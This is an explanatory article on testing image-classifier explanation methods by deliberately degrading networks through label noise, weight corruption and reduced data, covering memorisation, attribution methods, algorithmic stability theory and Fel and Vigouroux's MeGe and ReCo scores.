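# Degrading neural networks on purpose to test whether explanations reflect generalisation

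## Generalisation, memorisation and explanations of single predictions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Because nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, researchers have built methods to explain a network's individual predictions, but checking whether those explanations are good has proved harder. One way is to damage a network on purpose, by giving it wrong training labels, corrupting its weights or withholding training examples, and see whether its explanations get worse along with its performance on new data. Fel and Vigouroux (2020) did this in *Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several classes. They drew on the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*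 (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which compare the explanations of an intact network with those of a randomised one.

### Training accuracy and test accuracy

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that a network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on examples held back from training, and it measures generalisation, which is how well the network performs on data outside its training set. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the formal version in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, where the quantity of interest is the true risk, the probability that the network misclassifies a new example drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Nobody knows the full distribution of examples, so the true risk can't be computed and is estimated from the test set.

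A wide gap usually points to memorisation, meaning that the network has fitted individual training examples without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how far memorisation can go in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They randomly labelled all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so that nothing connected the pictures to the labels. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The networks were versions of Inception, a standard image classifier of the time, and the figures below come from runs without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

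| Training set | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 39.73 |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 95.09 |

Blind guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for new pictures. Yet they fitted all or nearly all of their training labels, and training took only slightly longer than with true labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input features each, and large networks have more weights than that.

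Classical learning theory struggled to explain this because it guarantees a small gap only for models too limited to fit arbitrary labels. The networks in the table can fit arbitrary labels, yet they generalise when trained on real ones. A popular reply is that training favours the simplest of the many solutions that fit the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation, so as of August 2026 they regard the puzzle as open. For testing explanations, the relevant fact is that the two CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture and the same perfect training score, but one of them is useless. If explanations reveal what a network relies on, they should differ between the two.

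### Attribution: scoring the parts of an input

Most of these explanations are attributions, which score each input feature by its importance to one prediction. In a photograph, the features are pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the picture. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a photo of several sheep in which the classifier ResNet50 also detected a cow. The heat map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few black sheep.

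There is no uniquely correct heat map to check an explanation against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is one prediction to account for and an unknown score for each feature, so infinitely many sets of scores are possible. Each method chooses among them by making its own assumptions. Seven of these methods recur in the degradation experiments.

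The oldest of these methods is the gradient, or saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman presented in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It scores each pixel by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which measures how much the class score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. They used only the size of the derivative, not its sign.

Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's own value. In a linear model, the product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. However, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is encoded as zero, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on the ball.

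*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which addresses a different weakness. Suppose a network's output equals its single input x until x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline (for images, usually a black picture) to the actual input, averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled. With a baseline of 0, this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. The method is still a common starting point. For example, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep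 Networks* (2025) builds on it and considers paths other than the straight line.

SmoothGrad reduces speckle in heat maps. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle came from derivatives that change sharply between almost identical images, so they added random noise to the image, computed the gradient map for each noisy copy and averaged the results. Around 50 copies were enough. They also acknowledged that the speckle might be real, because the network might depend on pixels scattered across the picture.

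Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which still preserves roughly where things are in the image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each of that layer's internal maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, then sum the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, but it separates classes well. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map covers the cat and the "boxer" map covers the dog.

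*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as the calculation passes backwards through the network. The resulting maps are clean and sharp, but Wang and colleagues note that they cannot show evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the maps for the cat and the dog in the cat-and-dog photo were almost identical, which is a concern if the maps are used to explain why a network chose one animal over the other.

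RISE needs no access to the network's internals. It repeatedly hides random parts of the image, records the class score each time, and gives each pixel the average score of the versions where it stayed visible. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes this independence from the network's architecture as RISE's main advantage.

### Measuring how similar two explanations are

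Degradation experiments usually use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how much an explanation has changed. It compares only the order in which two explanations rank the features, not the scores they assign.

For an input with four features, A, B, C and D, one explanation might give scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the features rank 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another might give 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which swaps A and B. With n features, a rank difference d for each, and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences here are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. An identical order gives 1 and a reversed order gives −1. If the second explanation ranked the features 2, 4, 1 and 3 instead, the correlation would be 0, meaning the two sets of ranks are uncorrelated.

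Signed scores complicate the use of rank correlation to compare explanations. Suppose an explanation's scores are 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, where a minus marks evidence against the class, and damaging the network flips every sign. The rank correlation between the explanations before and after the damage is −1 if the signs are kept and 1 if they are removed before ranking. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions, and the choice can decide whether a method seems to respond to damage. Fel and Vigouroux use one minus the absolute value of the correlation as a distance, so a completely reversed order counts as no change, which is questionable for signed attributions.

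### A true description of a bad rule

Two questions about an explanation are easily confused. The first is whether it accurately describes what the network computes, which is its fidelity. The second is whether the computation it describes works on new data.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same search engine, but reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set reached 90%. The first maps were useful because they accurately showed that the network had learned a bad rule. Maps that highlighted stethoscopes and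 white coats would have looked more sensible but misrepresented what the network used.

It is risky to grade explanations by human judgement for the same reason. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a heat map that highlights the road is correct, even though it will score lower on a test that counts only pixels inside a hand-drawn box around the car.

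Researchers therefore measure fidelity against the network itself. Fel and Vigouroux do this by resetting random subsets of pixels to a baseline value and measuring how far the class score drops each time. The fidelity score is the correlation, over many subsets, between this drop and the total attribution of the reset pixels. The calculation does not take into account whether the network's answer is right, so a network that predicts badly can still have explanations with very high fidelity. When Fel and Vigouroux damaged ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, even strong damage barely changed the fidelity scores.

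A faithful explanation of a memorising network should show memorisation. For example, a network might learn to answer "truck" for a photo of a frog that was randomly given that label in the training set. Frogs in general have nothing to do with the label, so the network must be using something peculiar to this photo, perhaps a bright patch in one corner or the exact outline of this frog. A faithful heat map would highlight that feature, but it would show only where the network found its evidence, not why that place mattered. A neat outline of the frog could mean that the network responds to frogs in general or that it has stored this one. If the map is unintelligible, the fault may lie with the network or with the explanation method. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish these two cases, so they used axioms instead.

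A single heat map will rarely show whether a network has memorised its training data. Comparing networks is more promising, because if they memorise, the explanation of the frog photo should depend heavily on whether that photo was in the training set. Fel and Vigouroux's two scores, MeGe and ReCo, both start from such comparisons. Testing whether these scores follow generalisation requires networks that are known to generalise poorly, and the simplest way to get them is to degrade networks on purpose.

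### Three ways to damage a network

To add label noise, the experimenter replaces a set share of the training labels with wrong ones before training; Fel and Vigouroux used 5%, 10% and 30%. The harm should come through memorisation, because a network can fit a wrong label only by storing the example. Zhang and colleagues found support for this when they raised the share of corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. Their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. (They drew the corrupted labels at random from all ten classes, so about a tenth were correct by chance.) At intermediate levels, the networks still learned the real pattern in the correct labels and memorised the rest. A network trained with moderate label noise therefore both generalises and memorises, and its explanations for ordinary pictures may look normal.

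With reduced data, the network trains on only a fraction of the available examples, all correctly labelled. A smaller set is easier to fit and excludes fewer bad rules. Even for simple models, learning theory guarantees that training error is close to true risk only when the sample is large enough. Training accuracy should therefore stay high while test accuracy falls, as it does under label noise. But because the labels are correct, the network doesn't have to learn anything false to fit them. What it learns may be correct for the examples it saw and fail on cases the sample left out, such as black sheep.

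Weight corruption is applied after training. The experimenter adds random noise to the network's weights, as Fel and Vigouroux did, or overwrites them with random values one layer after another, as Adebayo and colleagues did. This damages both the general rules and the memorised examples the network had learned, so training accuracy falls too. A ten-class network with entirely random weights should get about 10% right on both the training and test sets, a generalisation gap of roughly zero, while the intact CIFAR-10 network in the table had a gap of 14 points. Judged by the gap alone, the random network would wrongly appear to generalise better. Test accuracy is therefore the measure to use for weight corruption, and a change in the explanations may mean only that the network has stopped working.

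## Theory: why explanations should be stable when a network generalises

The argument for expecting better explanations from networks that generalise starts with a result about learning procedures. If removing one training example barely changes what a procedure produces, the procedure can't depend much on memorised examples, and its training error is a good guide to its error on new data. Fel and Vigouroux applied the same reasoning to heat maps. Their extension is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the original result, and there are simple counterexamples. Other researchers have since proved narrower theorems about explanations and generalisation.

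### Algorithmic stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned the idea into bounds on the gap between training error and error on new data. They measure errors with a loss, a number that is higher the worse a model's answer is. A learning procedure has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β. Suppose there are n training examples, drawn independently from the same source, and the loss always lies between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

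expected loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/50,000, the terms after the training loss add up to about 0.027. With β = 0.01 they add up to about 11, which makes the bound useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The bound is only informative if β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Stability controls the gap because, averaged over random training sets, the gap equals the rise in loss on a training example when that example is replaced by another before training. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a gap of about 90 percentage points. Replacing an image in that network's training set would therefore raise the error rate on that image from 0 to about 90% on average.

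How stable a classifier looks depends on where the change is measured. The nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training set and gives each new picture the label of the most similar stored one. If the labels are random, this is pure memorisation. Yet removing one of 50,000 stored pictures changes the answer for a new picture with a probability of at most 1 in 50,000, so the classifier looks extremely stable on new pictures. The instability appears only at the removed picture, whose label the classifier has lost. Bousquet and Elisseeff call the average change at the removed example pointwise hypothesis stability, and they prove a second, weaker bound from it. This measure is the closest precursor to MeGe, which is also computed on the example that one network did not see.

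The theory fits neural networks poorly. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume a deterministic procedure, but network training usually involves random choices. They also warn that their method gives no good bounds for procedures that only minimise training error. It works best for procedures that accept some training errors in exchange for a simpler model, but the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted their CIFAR-10 training sets perfectly.

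### From the loss to explanations: MeGe and ReCo

Fel and Vigouroux measure the stability of the explanation instead of the loss. In a revised version of their paper, published in 2022 with Cadène and Serre, they describe this as a relaxed version of algorithmic stability. Retraining a network for every removed image would take far too much computation, so they split the data set into k equal parts, called folds, and train k networks with the same architecture, each on all the folds but one. They used five folds and checked that the networks' accuracies were within about 3 points of each other.

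Every image then has one network that never saw it and four that trained on it. Fel and Vigouroux generate an explanation for the image from each of the five networks, then measure the distance between the explanation from the network that never saw it and each of the other four. They skip comparisons between two networks that trained on the image, since both may have memorised it and so produce matching explanations.

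Each distance goes into one of two sets. If both networks classify the image correctly, it goes into S=, where distances should be small. If only one of them is correct, it goes into S≠, where distances should be large, because the same explanation shouldn't justify two contradictory answers. If both are wrong, Fel and Vigouroux discard the comparison. MeGe uses only the first set:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean distance in S=).

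ReCo measures how well a single threshold separates the two sets. It is 1 if every distance in S= lies below every distance in S≠, and 0 if no threshold does better than chance.

This is a much rougher test than removing one example. With five folds, any two networks share three of their four training folds, so a quarter of each network's training images are missing from the other's. The distance between their explanations reflects all of these differences and any variation between random initialisations.

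Some of the MeGe scores that Fel and Vigouroux report are below 0.5, which is impossible under their stated definitions. Their distance is one minus the absolute rank correlation, so it can't exceed 1, and MeGe therefore can't fall below 0.5. They must have used a different distance or a different formula to calculate those scores.

### A worked example

Suppose S= contains the distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and S≠ contains 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean of S= is 0.35, so MeGe is 1/1.35, or 0.74.

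ReCo is based on balanced accuracy, a standard way to score a classifier when one class is larger than the other. The true positive rate is the share of S= at or below the threshold, and the true negative rate is the share of S≠ above it. ReCo is the highest value, over all thresholds, of the sum of these two rates minus 1. However, the fractions printed in the paper divide by the number of distances from both sets on one side of the threshold, rather than by the size of a single set.

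| Threshold | S= at or below | S≠ above | Score with standard rates | Score with printed fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | **0.75** | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | **0.80** |
| 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | undefined |

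The standard rate is the share of agreeing pairs that have similar explanations, while the printed fraction is the share of pairs with similar explanations that agree. With the standard rates, ReCo is 0.75, at a threshold of 0.4. With the printed fractions, the threshold is 0.5. Four of the five distances at or below 0.5 come from S=, and both distances above it come from S≠, so ReCo is 4/5 + 2/2 − 1 = 0.80.

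The difference matters for degradation experiments because the printed fractions depend on how common errors are. If each distance in S= occurred ten times, as it might with more accurate networks, the standard ReCo would still be 0.75, but the printed version would rise to 0.98. Damaging a network makes errors more common, so the printed version could fall even if the explanations were no less consistent. Fel and Vigouroux wanted a score that doesn't depend on accuracy, and they describe ReCo as balanced accuracy, so the printed fractions may be a mistake in the text.

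### Why this is an analogy and not a theorem

Bousquet and Elisseeff's bounds show that stability implies generalisation. Fel and Vigouroux need the reverse, that good generalisation implies stable explanations. The identity above supports part of this, since a small gap means that leaving an image out barely changes the loss on it, at least on average. But it doesn't follow that the explanation barely changes too.

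Suppose the inputs have eleven features. The first two are always equal, and the other nine are irrelevant. One network outputs the first feature and another outputs the second. They give identical answers on every input that can occur, so if one generalises perfectly, so does the other. Yet their gradients differ, because each is 1 for the feature its network outputs and 0 for the others. The rank correlation between the two gradients is −0.1, which gives a distance of 0.9. In an experiment with two folds and one network of each kind, MeGe would be 1/1.9, or 0.53, which is close to the minimum. Each explanation still accurately describes its own network.

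This situation is common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal. One remedy is to score groups of pixels instead of single ones. In the example, the scores of the two equal features add up to 1 for both networks. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in both theory and experiments that grouping makes saliency maps vary less (*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*).

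Gradients can also change a lot when predictions hardly change, even with a single feature. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a network's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 10. This ripple would barely affect a loss that depends only on the output, but it could dominate a gradient map.

The opposite failure is an explanation that is stable for the wrong reason. An edge detector marks the outlines in a picture without using the network at all. If its output is used as an explanation, it is identical for every network, so all the distances are 0 and MeGe is at its maximum of 1, even if the networks have memorised random labels. ReCo, however, is 0 with the standard rates, because no threshold can separate two sets of zeros (the printed fractions give 0/0). A high MeGe therefore means little unless ReCo is also high.

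Real attribution methods can have a milder form of the same problem. Fel and Vigouroux point out that gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply their scores by the image. Multiplying by the same image makes two networks' maps more alike, which raises MeGe.

*The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) uses "generalizability" in a different sense, to mean that a second network can learn to predict a method's explanations from the images. Tan tested this on handwritten digits. He faced a similar difficulty, because a method that gave every image the same simple explanation would be very easy to learn, so he added a check that explanations differ more between classes than within them.

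### Local explainability and test error

A theorem that does link explanations to accuracy comes from Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*. Their explanations are simple functions, such as linear ones, that imitate the network near a given input. The coefficients of a linear function play the same role as attribution scores. The question is how well these functions imitate the network, and Li and colleagues measure this with what they call mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, or MNF:

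MNF = average of (f(x) − g_x′(x))².

Here x is a real data point, x′ is a random point near it, f is the network and g_x′ is the simple function built to explain the network at x′. MNF measures how badly the explanation built at x′ predicts the network's output at x. Despite the name, a lower MNF is better. The more common measure builds the explanation at the real point and tests it at artificial points around it. Li and colleagues swapped the two so that the test points would come from the real data.

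Their main theorem bounds the network's mean squared error on new data. With high probability,

test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF on new data + 4 × MNF on training data + a complexity term.

Apart from constants and a logarithm, the complexity term is the product of two quantities. One measures how well the simple functions can fit random labels, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other measures how little the neighbourhoods of different training points overlap, and it ranges from 1 if they all coincide to √n if none overlap. Smaller neighbourhoods make the network easier to imitate but overlap less, and with too little overlap the complexity term stops shrinking as data are added. The bound is therefore useful only if simple functions can imitate the network closely over fairly wide regions.

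The theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect a network that memorises to be harder to explain. Suppose a network has fitted noisy training values perfectly, its test error is 0.7, and the complexity term is 0.1. The two MNF terms must then add up to at least 0.6, so simple explanations can't imitate the network well. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a network that is hard to explain may still generalise well.

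The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, however, and it covers only networks that predict a bounded number, not a class. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that neighbourhoods barely overlap in high-dimensional data such as images, which makes the bound trivial there. These limits exclude most of the networks in the degradation experiments. The theorem also concerns how well simple functions imitate one network, whereas MeGe compares the explanations of different networks.

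Li and colleagues tested the bound on several small regression data sets. At some neighbourhood widths, the overlap factor grew only about as fast as n^0.2, without a sharp rise in MNF. Ignoring the logarithm, the complexity term then shrinks like n^−0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as much data.

They also proved a bound on how well the explanations themselves carry over to new data. MNF on new data is at most MNF on the data used to fit the explanations, plus a similar complexity term. This version requires the network to have been trained on separate data. In most of the experiments, the difference between the two MNF values shrank as the neighbourhoods widened, as the theorem predicts.

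### Saliency maps and the size of the training set

For image classifiers, the most relevant theory is about gradient maps. In *On the Generalization of Gradient-based Neural Network Interpretations*, Choi and Farnia ask how much training data a network needs before its maps can be trusted. They compare the trained network with the network of the same architecture that has the lowest expected loss on new data. The explanation loss for an image is the distance between the two networks' maps for that image. They bound the difference between the average explanation loss on new images and the average on the training images.

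For plain gradients and integrated gradients, Choi and Farnia's bound shrinks as the training set grows, but it is larger than the earlier bound on classification error that they build on. The extra factor depends on how strongly each layer can stretch its input. For a network with three layers that can each double their input, the factor is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. Choi and Farnia conclude that trustworthy maps need more data than accurate predictions do. The theory only suggests this, because a larger upper bound doesn't prove that the true quantity is larger.

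The theorem also requires the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, to have a slope that changes smoothly. The popular ReLU function doesn't qualify because it has a kink at zero, and the ResNets in many of these experiments use ReLU.

SmoothGrad needs no such assumption, because averaging over noisy copies of the input removes ripples like the one described above. Choi and Farnia use an identity called Stein's lemma to write the SmoothGrad map in terms of the network's outputs on those copies, without any slopes. So if two networks' class scores differ by at most ε on every input, their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most ε√d/σ, where d is the number of input features and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

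So for SmoothGrad, similar outputs do imply similar explanations, provided the outputs are similar on the noisy copies as well as on real data. The two networks in the eleven-feature example agree only when the first two features are equal. Random noise makes those features unequal, so the networks' SmoothGrad maps differ as much as their gradients do.

The resulting bound on the explanation gap is about √d/σ times the main term of the bound on classification error. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, this factor is about 277 when σ = 0.2. More noise lowers this factor, but only while the noise is small compared with the image. Too much noise pushes all maps towards the same uninformative result.

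A small explanation gap also doesn't guarantee a good explanation, as Choi and Farnia note. In the eleven-feature example, both networks are equally good, so either could serve as the best network. If we choose the first, the second network's explanation loss is √2 on every image, old or new, so the gap is zero even though the two networks' maps never match.

Choi and Farnia trained networks on 6.25% to 50% of three image data sets: CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 (photos of 256 kinds of object) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). They used one network to design small changes to a test image, then measured how much these changes altered a second network's integrated gradients map. For ResNets, the table gives the rank correlation between the second network's maps before and after the change.

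| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 6.25% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Four other architectures showed the same decline. Its meaning is less clear, but it is better evidence that maps become more fragile with less data than that networks disagree more. Choi and Farnia reason that if two networks have similar maps, changes designed using one should hardly affect the other. The opposite seems more likely, since a change that disrupts one network's map should also disrupt the map of a near-identical network.

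Choi and Farnia's direct comparison supports the claim about disagreement. They trained pairs of networks on separate portions of the data and found that, as the portions shrank, the correlation between the networks' explanation maps fell faster than the correlation between their predictions. Grad-CAM maps also became more alike with more data, and they matched almost perfectly when both networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The shared starting weights, as well as the extra data, may have contributed to that match.

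SmoothGrad also brought the maps of paired networks closer together, and more noise brought them closer still. But Choi and Farnia measured closeness as a plain distance, and smoothing tends to shrink the gradients. Two maps that both shrink towards zero get closer even if they highlight different pixels.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, used measures that are less open to this objection. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map. The overlap, meaning the number of shared pixels divided by the number highlighted in either map, was 0.061 for plain gradients and 0.122 for SmoothGrad. Chance would give about 0.005 for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the maps overlapped more than chance would predict, but the two networks still highlighted mostly different pixels.

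Ye and Farnia also proved an algorithmic stability theorem for saliency maps. They replace the best network's map with the average map over all possible training sets of the same size. The loss is a map's distance from this average, and stability is the most that changing one training example can alter that loss. As in the original theory, stability bounds the gap between the loss on new images and the loss on training images. This gap again concerns the maps, not the network's accuracy.

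For plain gradients, their bound on the stability error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n and rises with the number of training steps. The bound holds if the training loss changes smoothly with the weights, and the weights and inputs are bounded. With SmoothGrad, increasing σ lowers the bound further but moves the map away from the plain gradient map. Ye and Farnia call this a loss of fidelity, though it measures only the distance between the two maps, not how accurately the smoothed map describes the network. They recommend less smoothing to find out why a network made a mistake, and more to learn about the subject matter of the data.

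These results apply most directly to reduced data, since the bounds loosen as the training set shrinks. They apply less directly to label noise, which changes the relationship between inputs and labels. Ye and Farnia point out that their analysis keeps that relationship fixed. The theory concerns changes to the training set, so it doesn't cover weight corruption, which happens after training.

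## The experiment with all three degradations

In their 2020 preprint, Fel and Vigouroux applied label noise, reduced data and weight corruption to the same type of network and scored its explanations each time. They used MeGe, which is high when an image's explanation changes little between networks trained with and without that image, and ReCo, which is high when networks with different predictions for an image also have different explanations for it. Both scores generally fell as the damage increased, but with reduced data some MeGe scores hardly moved and others rose. The published version, *How Good Is Your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2022), leaves out the reduced-data runs. Neither version gives the test accuracy of the damaged networks, so the experiment shows that damage affects explanations, but it doesn't show how closely explanations follow generalisation.

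### Networks, images and damage

Fel and Vigouroux trained ResNet-18 networks, which are 18-layer versions of a standard image classifier, on four sets of small pictures. Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. EuroSAT contains 27,000 satellite images of ten kinds of land. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

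Each data set had ten conditions. One was no damage, and the others were three levels of each degradation:

- 5%, 10% or 30% of the training labels wrong
- Gaussian noise on 5%, 10% or 30% of the weights
- training on 75%, 50% or 25% of the data

The experiment used five networks per condition, one for each fold, for a total of 50 networks per data set and 200 overall. The 60 networks with corrupted weights needed no new training.

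Each network trained on four of the five folds, so an undamaged CIFAR-10 network trained on 48,000 pictures. A CIFAR-10 network with 30% wrong labels trained on the same number, of which 33,600 were correctly labelled, and one with a quarter of the data trained on 12,000. In the published version, Fel and colleagues report that the undamaged networks were about 95% accurate on EuroSAT, 92% on Fashion-MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10.

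The paper's description of the weight noise is less clear. The noise came from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a second parameter of 0.5 that could be the standard deviation or the variance. According to the main text of the published version, the noise went into 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers, but according to the appendix, it went into every convolutional layer and the level of damage determined how many weights it reached. The appendix is probably right, since 5% of 18 layers is less than one layer.

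### How far the scores fell

These are some of the MeGe scores in the preprint's appendix.

| Data set | Explanation method | Damage | MeGe before | MeGe after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 25% of the data | 0.723 | 0.641 | −0.082 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | noise on 30% of weights | 0.723 | 0.588 | −0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 30% wrong labels | 0.723 | 0.531 | −0.192 |
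| EuroSAT | integrated gradients | 50% of the data | 0.404 | 0.438 | +0.034 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, all three degradations lowered MeGe, and wrong labels lowered it most. The networks with 30% wrong labels had nearly three times as many correctly labelled images as the networks with a quarter of the data, yet their score fell more than twice as far. A shortage of correct examples can't explain the larger drop, so the wrong labels must have done harm themselves. This fits the idea that memorisation makes explanations unstable, although the wrong labels may simply have reduced accuracy more than the lack of data did.

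MeGe leaves out most of the mislabelled pictures. For example, if a photo of a frog is labelled "truck", a network that never saw the photo will probably answer "frog", and a network that memorised it will answer "truck". Whichever label counts as correct, one network is right and the other is wrong, so the comparison goes into ReCo's second set of distances and is left out of MeGe. If the networks fitted their wrong labels, as those of Zhang and colleagues did, the drop in MeGe from 0.723 to 0.531 came almost entirely from correctly labelled pictures. The heat maps of these pictures would then differ more from one network to the next, though each might still look normal on its own.

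That inference depends on how well the networks fitted the wrong labels, which Fel and Vigouroux don't report. They trained the networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and makes memorisation harder. If the networks didn't learn some of the wrong labels, both would predict "frog" more often. Some mislabelled pictures would then count towards MeGe after all, provided Fel and Vigouroux judged the predictions by the true labels.

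### Where less data did not lower the score

Some scores rose when the networks were trained on less data, although Fel and Vigouroux describe a steady fall as the damage increases. On EuroSAT, the MeGe of integrated gradients rose from 0.404 with all the data to 0.438 with half. On CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad's MeGe was higher at every reduced size than with the full data. The saliency score on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.449 to 0.435, and with five networks per condition, a difference that small could be due to chance.

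The EuroSAT result may not be evidence against MeGe. The undamaged networks were about 95% accurate, which suggests the task is easy, and each network still had about 10,800 images when trained on half of the data. If test accuracy hardly changed, there was no reason for MeGe to fall.

The CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain away like this. That data set has only 600 pictures per class, so the networks trained on 480 per class with the full training set and 120 with a quarter of it. Accuracy almost certainly dropped, but SmoothGrad's score still went up. The theory gives no reason to expect this, since Ye and Farnia's bounds for smoothed maps loosen as the training set shrinks.

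One possible cause is that MeGe counts only pictures that both networks classify correctly, so it increasingly reflects the easy ones as accuracy falls. If easy pictures have more stable explanations, average stability can rise even though the explanation of every picture has become less stable. For example, suppose half the pictures are easy, with a distance of 0.3 between explanations, and half are hard, with a distance of 0.7, so the average distance is 0.5. If damage raises these distances to 0.4 and 0.8 but the networks now get all the hard pictures wrong, the average distance falls to 0.4. Comparing only pictures that the networks get right at every level of damage would remove this effect.

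The five folds may also explain why less data had such a small effect. Any two networks share three quarters of their training pictures, and that proportion stays the same however small the data set becomes (assuming Fel and Vigouroux reduced the data before splitting it into folds). Choi and Farnia trained their pairs of networks on separate pictures and found that agreement clearly fell as the training sets shrank. The shared pictures in Fel and Vigouroux's experiment could hide much of that fall.

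### What changed in the published version

For the 2022 version, Fel and colleagues dropped CIFAR-100 and added 50 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, with larger images of 224 by 224 pixels. The ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s with about 88% accuracy. They also added RISE to the explanation methods and included random heat maps as a control. Every real method scored higher than the random maps.

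Fel and colleagues kept label noise and weight corruption at the same levels as before, and report that MeGe and ReCo dropped further for all methods as the damage increased. Grad-CAM and RISE were among the most sensitive. They count this as a pass for both scores, but call the test necessary but not sufficient. They report using 175 networks. Four data sets with seven conditions and five networks per condition would make 140, and a fifth data set would bring the total to 175, so the figure may still include CIFAR-100.

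The published version omits the reduced-data experiments without explanation. It seems to use largely the same networks. The undamaged networks' scores of 0.723 for Grad-CAM and 0.449 for saliency on CIFAR-10, and 0.404 for integrated gradients on EuroSAT, reappear as 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40.

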